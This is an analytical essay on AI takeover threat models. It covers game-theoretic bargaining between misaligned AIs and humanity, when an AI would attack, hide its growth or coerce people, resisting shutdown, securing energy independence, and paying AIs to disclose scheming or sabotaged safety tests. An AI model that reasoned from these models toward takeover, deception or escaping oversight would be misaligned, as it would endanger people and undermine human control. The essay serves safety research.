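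In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, compares three ways an AI could spare people. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Keeping people physically alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take the least, perhaps a trillionth or less. So an AI that cared very slightly about people might save them without preserving the Earth as their home.

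The notes also give rough odds, assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken control. Redwood Research puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 percent, and the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70 percent chance that the AIs have such a motive and it is enough. After adjusting for AIs with stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Redwood Research estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people brings the chance of extinction to about 25 percent and the expected share of people who die to half. The estimated chance of survival depends partly on more exotic motives than kindness, such as an AI keeping people in case it later meets aliens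 who would pay for them.

One reader of the notes put the chance of even slight regard for people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about actual people, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over, so the cases where one does take over are those where training went badly. This is a problem for Christiano's comparison with human kindness, because the AIs that take over are not a fair sample of the AIs that companies might build. But training can fail partly, and an AI could care far too much about its project while still caring a little about people, as in the misalignment that Thorstad calls swamping.

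### Sparing the Earth early

The billionth and trillionth in these estimates are shares of what an AI could have in the long run. Early on, when it can use only the Earth's energy, sparing humans would take a much larger share. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 GW would power every human body.

| What the AI leaves for people | Share of present human energy use | Share of sunlight reaching the Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
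|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to run 8 billion bodies (8 × 10¹¹ W) | 4 percent | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 475 trillion |
| Present human energy use (2 × 10¹³ W) | All of it | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 19 trillion |
| All the Earth's sunlight (1.7 × 10¹⁷ W) | 8,500 times as much | All of it | 1 in 2.2 billion |

(The top row is too low for people who eat ordinary food, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them.)

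An AI that depended on today's power stations would have no energy left for itself if it let people keep what they now use. If it could use the Sun's whole output, it could leave them the same amount by giving up one part in 19 trillion. Its behaviour could therefore change completely even if it cared about people exactly as much as before, and the dangerous period would be early on, while it still relied on power stations.

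However, an AI that held back early would not lose that share of its resources for ever. It would only fall behind schedule. Suppose its industry doubles in a time D, and it uses only a fraction f of the energy it could take on the Earth before it moves into space. If its industry starts out smaller by that fraction and then grows at the same rate, the delay is

D × log₂(1/f).

Leaving people half the energy would set the AI's growth back by one doubling, and leaving them 99 percent would set it back by 6.6 doublings. The second delay would be six and a half weeks if its industry doubles every week, or almost seven years if it doubles every year. The estimates of a one-month delay therefore assume either very fast growth or an early move off the planet. An early move is plausible for a capable AI, since machines could launch material more easily from the Moon and Mercury, which have weak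 gravity and almost no air, than from Earth.

A patient AI would lose little even with the slow version. Seven years is about one part in 700 million of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, and a month is about one part in 60 billion.

But an AI may have reasons to hurry even if it isn't impatient by nature. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. People might also build a rival AI while it waits. If each month of delay carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss from that risk would be about 60,000 times the loss from the month's missed sunlight. Christiano answers that once an AI is very powerful, it could make people harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI with the Sun's energy, but an AI that has barely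 gained control could need a large share of its resources to guard eight billion people.

Competition between AIs would put humans in more danger. An AI that falls 6.6 doublings behind a rival that was once its equal is about a hundredth of the rival's size, and may then lose everything to it. If one AI does less to spare people, even without hating them, every other AI in the race will be under pressure to do the same. Redwood Research lists such a race among the cases where an AI's slight regard for humans would fail to protect them, provided that the AIs couldn't agree to slow down together. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Such a conflict might ruin the Earth even if each AI preferred to leave it alone.

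### Which facts about its goals would matter

An AI might also want only a limited amount of energy. If one power station were enough for everything it values, it would have no use for a Dyson sphere and would lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky doubts that we should expect AIs to be content with limited resources. He says that a friend who seems to have no ambition has never been offered the universe, so we can't be sure he would turn it down. He also points out that many people stop working after they earn a million dollars, but Elon Musk kept going. The Musk example is the stronger point because, if there are many AIs, people are safe only if every AI is content or the contented ones restrain the rest.

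With a single AI, much depends on how its goals combine. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that one open-ended goal among a thousand limited ones would be enough to give an AI a use for all the energy there is. That is true if none of the other goals concerns the Earth. But if one of them is that the people alive now should go on living, it still matters after the AI has met it, because using up the Earth would undo it. The AI then has to weigh how much using up the Earth would advance its open-ended goal against how much it would set back the goal about people.

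How much the open-ended goal would gain depends heavily on time. The table gives the costs for an AI with each of four goals, as a share of what it could otherwise achieve:

| The AI's goal | Leaving the Earth its sunlight for ever | Waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| A job that needs one power station and has no deadline | Nothing | Nothing |
| As much energy as possible over the Sun's lifetime | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 1 part in 60 billion |
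| The same, but each year's energy counts 10 percent less than the last | 1 part in 2.2 billion once it has the whole Sun | About 1 part in 115 |
| As much energy as possible in the next 12 months | Possibly almost everything | At least 1 part in 12 |

The month matters about 500 million times as much to the AI that discounts later years as to the patient one, though both want energy without limit. So whether a goal is endless makes less difference than people on both sides often assume. An AI with an endless goal could still spare people if it is patient and cares about them a little, while a goal that ends in a year could be deadly. It is somewhat reassuring that impatient AIs have less to gain from a slow and risky takeover. Redwood Research adds that they would be more willing to accept a deal that rewarded them soon.

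It also matters whether the AI wants people to survive or to prosper. The reader who disputed the odds gives an example in which an AI counts each killing as a loss of 1, each star that it uses itself as a gain of 1,000, and each star that people use as a gain of 10. By its standards, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. It would therefore delay its expansion to keep them alive, but it would never give them a star, because it would lose 990 by letting them use one it could use itself.

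## When taking pays better than trading

An AI that cares nothing about people will still buy from them if it expects to gain more that way than by fighting. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, based a rule on this comparison. The AI weighs what it expects from cooperating against what it expects from an attack, which may succeed or fail. In symbols, it attacks if

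pW + (1 − p)L > C.

Here p is its chance of winning, W is what victory is worth to it, L is what it would have left after a defeat, and C is what it gets by cooperating. Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance of winning that would tempt it:

p > (C − L) / (W − L).

If the AI values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and cooperation at 40, it attacks only when its chance of winning is above 40 percent.

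Shulman argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might beat humanity but can't be confident of it, because a lower chance of winning also weakens its motive to fight. Suppose the AI would win with probability p, and that losing is worth 0 to it and winning 100. If people think cooperation is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the AI, the chance that it attacks is p, and the chance that it attacks and wins is p². That is 81 percent at p = 0.9 and 9 percent at p = 0.3. An AI that attacked whatever the odds would win 30 percent of the time in the second case.

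The value of cooperation matters as much as the AI's strength. An AI that could get 99 percent of what it wants from one power station would need a better than 99 percent chance of winning before it attacked. If nobody can make AIs reliably safe, Shulman suggests building ones with wants this easy to satisfy, and committing credibly to treat them well enough that victory would add little. By contrast, an AI that expects people to switch it off once they discover its goals gains no more from cooperation than from defeat, so C equals L and any chance of winning is worth taking. Barnett's claim that a takeover would usually be a bad plan depends on C being fairly high.

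An AI may also have less reason to wait if a rival AI could act first. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes an AI that attacks at poor odds for this reason. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 percent chance after a year's preparation, but there is a 90 percent chance that a rival blocks it before then. Waiting gives it only a 6 percent chance, so it does better to attack now unless people offer it something worth more than a 10 percent chance of victory. Such an attack would probably fail, but Sotala points out that it could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

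### The deals that beat a war

People can raise C by offering the AI more. Barnett argues that a deal can spare both sides the losses of fighting. The political scientist James Fearon used a formal version of this argument in 1995 to ask why countries ever go to war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to AIs of roughly human power whose goals conflict with ours.

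Suppose everything the AI and people want has a total value of 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to people. The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.6, and people prefer any deal that leaves them more than 0.2, so both sides prefer a deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 to a war.

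Goldstein sets up the costs a little differently. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of the pot, so the AI expects p(1 − d) and people expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4, and any AI share from 0.4 to 0.6 would keep the peace. (The paper prints the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the share people would keep. The AI's share is 1 minus that.)

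A deal that beats war may still be a bad one for people. The most they can get is their chance of winning plus what the AI would lose by fighting, which is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 in the example. If the AI were 99.9 percent sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, they could get only about a thousandth of the pot. A thousandth of the energy humanity uses now would power about one in forty human bodies. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the same bargain could starve nearly everyone or make them enormously rich, depending on whether the pot is today's economy or the solar system.

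Goldstein doesn't apply his model to AIs vastly stronger than people, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power grows. He posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on a forum, where one reader doubted that "human level" covers as wide a range of abilities as Goldstein assumes. If AIs pass through that range in a few months, people will have little time to make a deal while they still have something to bargain with.

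### A promise the AI can't make

Under the theory, both sides can do better than war, so it needs an explanation for why wars happen. One is the commitment problem, which a shift in power can cause.

Suppose the AI and people settle on 0.7 for the AI and 0.3 for people. The AI then improves until its chance of winning is 0.95. War would then be worth 0.85 to it, so it demands at least 0.85 and leaves people at most 0.15. If people see this coming, they will fight before the AI improves, because they can expect 0.2 from fighting then and at most 0.15 from waiting.

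This war gives the AI 0.6 and people 0.2, which is less for each than the split they had agreed on. The AI might be willing to promise never to ask for more than 0.7, but nothing would force it to keep that promise later. In general, people do better to fight early if the AI's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the chance rises by 0.25 and the combined losses are 0.2.

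That comparison ignores what people receive before the AI grows stronger, which is reasonable only if the change comes quickly. Suppose people care about the next hundred years and the AI needs ten of them to reach full strength. It could let people have the whole pot for those ten years and 0.15 of it for the other ninety. People would then average 0.235 and the AI 0.765, which is better for both than war. If the AI needs only one year, the same offer gives people an average of 0.1585, which is worse for them than war, so they fight. A fast rise is therefore more dangerous than a slow one, even if the AI ends up equally strong.

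Fearon reached a similar conclusion about countries in 1996, arguing that rational sides may be able to bargain instead of fighting when power shifts gradually. Goldstein, however, expects AI to bring sudden shifts. Models sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and compute, and AIs that help to improve AIs could speed up progress further.

In this example, people start the war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a country striking before a rival could grow stronger, and notes that some scholars explain Germany's part in the First World War the same way. A preventive strike against an AI might only mean switching it off while people still can. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first or to hide how quickly it is improving.

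Some compromises themselves change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it will be a little stronger the next time they bargain. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, because people can then stop it whenever they like. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have the advantage in any later fight.

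### When each side expects to win

Poor information can cause a war even if nobody's strength is changing. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7, people put it at 0.3, and the damage from fighting would be 0.1 for each side. The AI expects a war to bring it 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it won't accept less. People also expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for themselves, so they won't offer the AI more than 0.4. No deal satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.4, which is more than the combined damage of 0.2. If the estimates had differed by 0.1, they could still have found a deal.

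Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI's strength would be hard to judge. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war. Nobody has fought a war against an AI before, and weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. Researchers also know little about how an AI plans.

But difficulty alone doesn't cause a war, since two sides that both guessed 0.5 could make a deal. Goldstein therefore gives reasons why the guesses would differ. AIs and people may analyse evidence in different ways, and both have a motive to bluff. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see nothing to negotiate about.

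An AI could try to correct people's estimate of its abilities by demonstrating them, but doing so may weaken the AI. For example, a company can repair a security flaw once the AI reveals it. Without a demonstration, though, people have no evidence beyond the AI's own claims. This problem seems harder to avoid with AIs than with armies, because a country can parade its tanks without helping anyone disable them.

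Once a war began, it might also be hard to limit. Goldstein draws on Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1960s that enemies hold back at obvious lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in our cities, so the two sides might not find a line they both recognise, even if both wanted a limited war.

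Other readers of the forum post objected that the model treats humanity and the AIs as two united parties, and that an AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane. Goldstein replies to the first objection that one AI, or several acting together, need only become strong enough to compete with states. The second is harder to answer in general, because bargaining works only if an offer changes what the AI does. Language models can discuss an offer sensibly, but that is weak evidence that their later actions would depend on it.

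### Robbing people once or taxing them for ever

In these examples, the amount available is fixed. But much of what people own is valuable only while people keep working, and a thief who takes everything this year may find little to take next year. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) builds four models around this idea. In each, the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own.

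In the opening model, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its compute and electricity. The AI gains most from an unpunished theft and least from a punished one, so it buys the zinc as long as it believes people would punish a theft. They will do so only if punishing the AI costs them less than the theft does. If the AI steals zinc worth $10 million, and punishing it would mean shutting down a power grid it runs, which would cost people $50 million, they won't punish it. An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts often. People might punish a small theft at a loss to discourage the next one, but a model with a single theft can't represent that.

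Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong neighbours. If it robs people, they can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking some of the zinc each year and leaving people enough to make them stay. It skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

S is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, and s is what it can get in each later year, after people have moved. T is what it gets in each year that it skims. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a gain next year is worth to the AI as a fraction of the same gain now. The condition comes from comparing the value of skimming forever, T/(1 − δ), with the value of taking everything, S + δs/(1 − δ).

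With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 2, the AI skims if δ is at least 80/98, or about 0.82, which means it values next year's zinc at least 82 percent as much as this year's.

This protection depends on people being able to leave and on the rival treating them better. Miners who leave can't take the mine with them. The AIs might also agree not to compete for people, which would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that AIs would respect one another's property but not ours.

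Thompson allows for such collusion, and his third model has a single AI that nobody can escape. The AI can still gain by taxing people instead of taking everything they have, because they would then have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in 1993. The condition is the same as before, except that T is now the yearly tax and s is what the AI can collect each year from people who have stopped trying.

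Thompson thinks that an AI would probably be patient enough to collect a yearly tax instead of taking everything at once, since it has no natural lifespan. But it may still expect to lose power. If it faces a 20 percent chance each year that a rival or a newer model replaces it, it should value next year's tax at no more than 80 percent of this year's. Taxing is the better choice only if that figure is at least 82 percent, so the AI would take everything at once.

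The model's weakest assumption is that T is larger than s, meaning that taxing people brings in more each year than the AI could get after robbing them. Suppose the AI can run the seized mines itself and earn 30 a year from them. The condition would then require δ to be at least 80/70, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. The table compares the total value of each plan to the AI:

| Discount factor δ | Tax people (T = 20) | Seize everything, then collect little (s = 2) | Seize everything, then run it well (s = 30) |
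|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 102 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 108 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 118 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 298 | 3,070 |

When s is 2, a sufficiently patient AI gains more from taxing people than from seizing their resources, but when s is 30, seizing is always better, and its advantage over taxing grows as the AI becomes more patient.

Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. But the worker whose wages couldn't buy the energy she needed is a counterexample, because a ruler would lose by keeping her alive. Comparative advantage also gives a patient AI no reason to support people who produce nothing.

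An AI that taxes people is still coercing them. Thompson calls the tax a kind of theft, and says the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people and looks after them so that they work better. His result is about how much people would lose to a stronger AI, and gives little support to the view that the AI would deal with them honestly.

### Selling what doesn't exist yet

In Thompson's last model, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one chance to take anything, so it gains nothing from people's future prosperity. People respond by producing only what they need to live. Robbing them then yields little, and an AI that wants a lot of zinc has to pay in advance and wait for people to produce it. The economist Peter Leeson used a similar model to explain how people in precolonial west-central Africa traded with bandits.

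The AI pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E,

where E is what the traded zinc is worth to it, I is what it gets by ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and β is how much it values something that arrives later compared with having it now. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 8, β has to be at least 0.8. If the AI could do almost as well alone, so that I is 9.9, it has to be at least 0.99. An AI that does better alone won't trade at all.

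Nobody has to organise a strike for this to work, because anyone who builds up a large stock will only lose it. If the AI is patient enough, people get the same payoff as in the model with working courts and police, even though Thompson describes this case as the bleakest.

The argument that trading pays better than taking depends on the AI being unable or unwilling to seize a zinc mine and dig for itself, or to force people to work by threatening them, as slave owners did. The zinc is in the ground whether or not people work, and if the AI wants the land, people can't protect themselves by producing less.

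Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the example with s = 30 shows that people who can't punish the AI or leave can lose everything even if it is perfectly patient. Its patience protects them only if their continued work is worth more to it than the things they own.

An AI that needs nothing from people would have no reason to take what they produce, but its factories might still poison their air or heat the planet. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that they would try harder to arrange this if the damage were great. But they would need something to pay with, and this would be hardest to find if the AI needed nothing from them.

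### Property and contracts for AIs

Several remedies follow from these models. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, even though they don't share all our goals.

They begin with a world in which AIs have no rights. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people could mean switching the AI off or retraining it, and an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering people. The figures are illustrative:

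| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off at peace than at war, but each does better by attacking whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down or change its goals. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help either. People would get nothing in return for respecting that right, so the AI would have little reason to trust them to do so.

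Salib and Goldstein also reject the most obvious contract, in which both sides promise not to attack. If the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. They propose many small contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some compute, and a court could enforce that. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. If both sides expect to trade at least that many times, neither gains by attacking a partner who wants to trade.

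They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only of a very patient agent. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day would have to value next year's gains at about 80 percent or more of this year's, and one that trades once a week would have to value them at about 97 percent or more. More frequent or more valuable trades would make peace easier to keep.

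Even when agents are patient, the option to trade doesn't rule out war. An AI that expects people to attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade, so the two sides could go to war because each fears the other, even if trust would have prevented it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but argue that the large rewards of trade make cooperation the more stable outcome.

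A harder problem is that their model fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides trade. As people and AIs grow richer, an attacker has more to seize, and an AI that receives compute in trade may become better at attacking. Goldstein himself says that bargains that strengthen one side are among the hardest to keep stable. Contracts with AIs could have this effect, though people would also grow stronger if they spent some of their gains on security.

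Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support their claim that trade can change how people treat an opponent, but they are weaker evidence about AIs, because neither group in these studies could multiply its strength within a few years or replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

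Goldstein has other suggestions that address the causes of war more directly. Better tests and war games would help both sides agree on who would win. Limits on how fast AIs improve would reduce the commitment problem. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. That might help contain a war, but it would also give the AIs a base that would be hard for people to inspect.

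### Paying a misaligned AI to come forward

People may bargain with a misaligned AI long before any court recognises its contracts. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways of trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes a hypothetical AI that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world. It could offer not to try if its developers don't delete it and it gets 20 percent of whatever is being divided. If they then show it safeguards that cut its chance to 5 percent, it would accept a smaller share. Fearon's theory suggests that it would settle for a share even smaller than its chance of winning. If fighting would lose it the equivalent of a tenth of the total, a 20 percent chance of winning is worth only 10 percent of the total to it.

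Better security therefore reduces what developers need to offer an AI in a deal, as well as making an attack less likely to succeed. At present, though, an AI that came forward would take a great risk, because its developers could use whatever it told them and then delete it. *Agenda* suggests that each side appoint an AI delegate to negotiate in a sealed system, which would publish the agreement and erase everything else. The agreement itself would still reveal some information. From a settlement of 20 percent, for example, the developers would get a good idea of how strong the AI thought it was.

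The larger objection is that neither side can guarantee that it will keep the deal. The developers are stronger today and could break it as soon as the AI has confessed, while the AI may be stronger later and could break it then. A company also can't promise a fifth of the world's resources, because it doesn't own them. *Agenda* proposes remedies such as building a record of kept promises, placing payments with a third party and giving each side some leverage over the other, but accepts that none would be enough alone. A record of keeping small promises is useful, but it doesn't show that either side would keep a promise when it could gain everything by breaking it.

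Some deals require only one side to trust the other's promises. If an AI hands over proof that it sabotaged a safety test, people already have what they wanted, and only the developers still have something to deliver. Such a deal is much easier to arrange than a lasting peace, and the evidence could help researchers prevent a later conflict.

Researchers have already tried paying an AI, on a small scale. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would object openly to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving them. They offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude accepted more than 75 percent of the time, and they paid. But offering money made no more difference than offering a chance to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's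 models. The result shows that a model's behaviour can change when it has an open way to disagree, but not that Claude wanted the money. It is also weak evidence of how an AI would act if it could gain much more by hiding its objections.

An AI also has good reason to doubt that an offer is real. Researchers often test models in invented situations without telling them, and a fake deal would be a good way to expose a misaligned AI. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies mark genuine offers with a label they never use falsely, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. The label would lose its value if a company used it falsely even once, so companies would have to give up some tests they still rely on.

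Payment could also encourage the wrong behaviour. If a company offered $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, an AI might scheme in order to sell the proof. Paying AIs according to the damage they could do would reward them for becoming more dangerous. It also isn't always clear who the other party to a deal is. Transformer notes that a promise from Claude in one conversation may not bind Claude in another.

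### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could test Shulman's rule by giving an AI a choice between a risky way to take something valuable and a safe offer that it trusts, then varying the odds of success and the value of the offer. If the rule describes the AI, the AI should switch from taking the risk to accepting the offer near a predictable point. If it took the risk even when the offer was clearly worth more by its own standards, paying AIs to cooperate would be much less promising. If it refused to steal even when theft was sure to succeed, it would have scruples that the rule leaves out. As with the tests of how much harm an AI would accept, the results would mean little if the AI recognised that it was being tested.

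In Thompson's models, the important comparison is between T and s. A company could measure how much a mine or a chip factory produces with its usual staff and how much when AIs and robots run it alone. As long as output collapses without people, a patient AI has a selfish reason to keep them working. If the automated plant earns more than the staffed one after paying for everything it uses, the AI no longer has that reason at plants of that kind, and the case for peace must depend on the AI's goals or on people's ability to punish it.

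The commitment problem would be very different if someone found a way to bind an AI that the AI couldn't undo after it became stronger. This might be a way to check that the AI's goals include keeping its agreements and that those goals will survive its next upgrade. People would need a similar way to bind the companies and governments on their own side. Without either, much depends on whether AIs grow stronger slowly enough that each new deal is worth more to people than fighting immediately, and on whether people can tell how strong the AIs have become.

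## Dependence on electricity and chips that people supply

An AI's position in any bargain or fight also depends on who keeps it running. At present people do, and most of them work outside data centres. Workers drill for gas and drive coal trains. Grid operators match supply to demand every second, because the grid fails if the two diverge. Transformers lower the voltage, pumps and fans remove heat, and technicians replace whatever breaks with parts from factories that have their own suppliers. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calls the supply chain for advanced chips one of the most complicated ever. Each step has only a few key companies, they work in different parts of the world, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

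If people stopped supplying this system, its parts would stop working at very different times. Microsoft now expects its offices and data centres to last 25 years instead of 15, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. Chips last for years, but a gas power station with no fuel stored on site shuts down almost as soon as its pipeline supply stops.

### If everyone died tomorrow

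Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI could lose too, because killing everyone today would leave nobody to run its power stations, make its spare parts or build its chips. Its existing chips would wear out after about five to seven years.

That estimate of chip life looks about right, and may be a little short. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists several models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, that cloud companies retired after seven to nine years, though the chips still worked. Nvidia's chief executive puts the life of a GPU at eight years or perhaps more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*, but Nvidia sells GPUs and so has an interest in a high estimate. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* reports that the investor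 Michael Burry gives them only two or three years. The article also cites a Meta study for a failure rate of 9 percent a year.

Zeoli thinks people have misread the Meta study. Meta counted 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 chips, and faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of them. That is about nine such stoppages a year for every hundred chips, but a restart fixes most memory errors. He estimates that staff at Delta, a research system in Illinois, had to replace under 1 percent of its chips a year. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces another popular claim, that GPUs last three years at most, to an anonymous source in what was probably a paid interview.

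Much of this dispute is about money. Amazon spreads the cost of AI hardware over five years and some others use six, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. A chip can stop being worth renting out long before it breaks, but an AI with no customers or competitors left could keep using it until it broke.

But all these lifetimes are for machines that people maintain. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta. One chip error put a machine out of action for 23 hours, until it had finished its other jobs and restarted. A memory fault lasted 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. An AI could watch for such faults and restart machines itself, but it would need a person or a robot to replace a circuit board. *ReviveMoE* (2026)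 cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

The table shows the share of machines that would still work if nobody repaired any:

| Rate of loss | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 percent a year (newer chips on Delta) | 99 percent | 96 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 percent a month | 78 percent | 30 percent | 9 percent |
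| 5 percent a month | 54 percent | 5 percent | 0.2 percent |

The first row overestimates how many machines would keep working, because it excludes failures of pumps, cables and power supplies. The other two rows give underestimates, since they count every failure as permanent. Even at the highest failure rate, an AI that began with a million machines would have about 2,000 left after ten years, which might be enough to run some copies of itself.

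Chips would probably be among the last things to fail. Coal and gas power stations would stop when fuel deliveries stopped, and the grid would probably fail sooner because nobody would be balancing supply and demand. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer. AI Impacts is right that an AI that killed everyone today would very likely doom itself, though losing electricity is a more pressing reason than chips wearing out.

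One reader complained that the argument leaves out obvious partial solutions because it was made without trying to solve the problem from the AI's side. An AI might stockpile chips, secure a few solar farms and keep enough robots for simple repairs while it rebuilt the rest. The success of that plan would depend on how long the rebuilding took. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. An AI might learn faster, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tried.

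A misaligned AI could practise supplying its own electricity and chips before it stopped relying on people. AI Impacts answers that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That is true of an AI working in secret, but less reassuring if companies are using AIs to run chip plants anyway.

The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. AI Impacts says that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to gather resources, but an AI that wants as much energy as possible in the next 12 months still has a strong reason to take it. Chips that wear out in seven years wouldn't deter that AI, though a grid that failed within days would.

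### Why needing people is limited protection

Dependence gives an AI a selfish reason to keep people alive and working. In the example of Shulman's rule, the AI attacked only if its chance of winning was above 40 percent. If victory were worth half as much to it because its machines would slowly run down afterwards, it would need a chance above 80 percent. Dependence also makes the AI less likely to win, since people could stop supplying it during the fight.

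However, an AI would not need everyone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee accepts this guess, although he and Cotra disagree about much else in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Fifty million people would be about 0.6 percent of humanity. The true number is larger, because those workers also need farmers, doctors and people to train their replacements. Even so, self-interest would give the AI a reason to protect people only as far as they were useful to it.

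A misaligned AI also wouldn't have to treat the people it needed well. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra says AIs could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical jobs. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might enslave or persuade the people it needed, but considers this hard because they are so numerous and live in so many countries. This is a good objection while the AI needs tens of millions of people, but Cotra points out that if it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough.

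Dependence also gives the AI a reason to secure its own energy early, because whoever can cut the power can stop it. Even an AI that needs no more electricity than it already gets would have this reason, much as a hospital buys a backup generator in case the power fails. Independence would make the AI more likely to win a fight, and it would lose less afterwards. The AI's need for people may therefore prevent conflict for now while giving it a motive to end that need.

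### Using, owning, operating and denying

"Control of energy" can mean at least four things, and an AI could get most of them without force. Suppose there is a gas power station beside its data centre:

| Kind of control | What the AI can do | How it could get this without coercion | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Run its computers on the station's electricity | Purchase or a supply contract | The seller |
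| Owning | Claim the station and its income as legal property | Purchase, if the law lets it own property or it works through a company | A court or government |
| Operating | Decide when the station runs | Delegation by the owner | The owner, if anyone else can run the station |
| Denying | Keep the electricity from other people | In part, by buying all the output or by running the switches for the owner | A government that can enforce an order to reconnect them |

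Different people often use, own, run and control the electricity supply. A household uses electricity without owning a power station, and a pension fund can own a power station without the expertise to run it. A grid operator can disconnect a town without owning the town's power station or its fuel.

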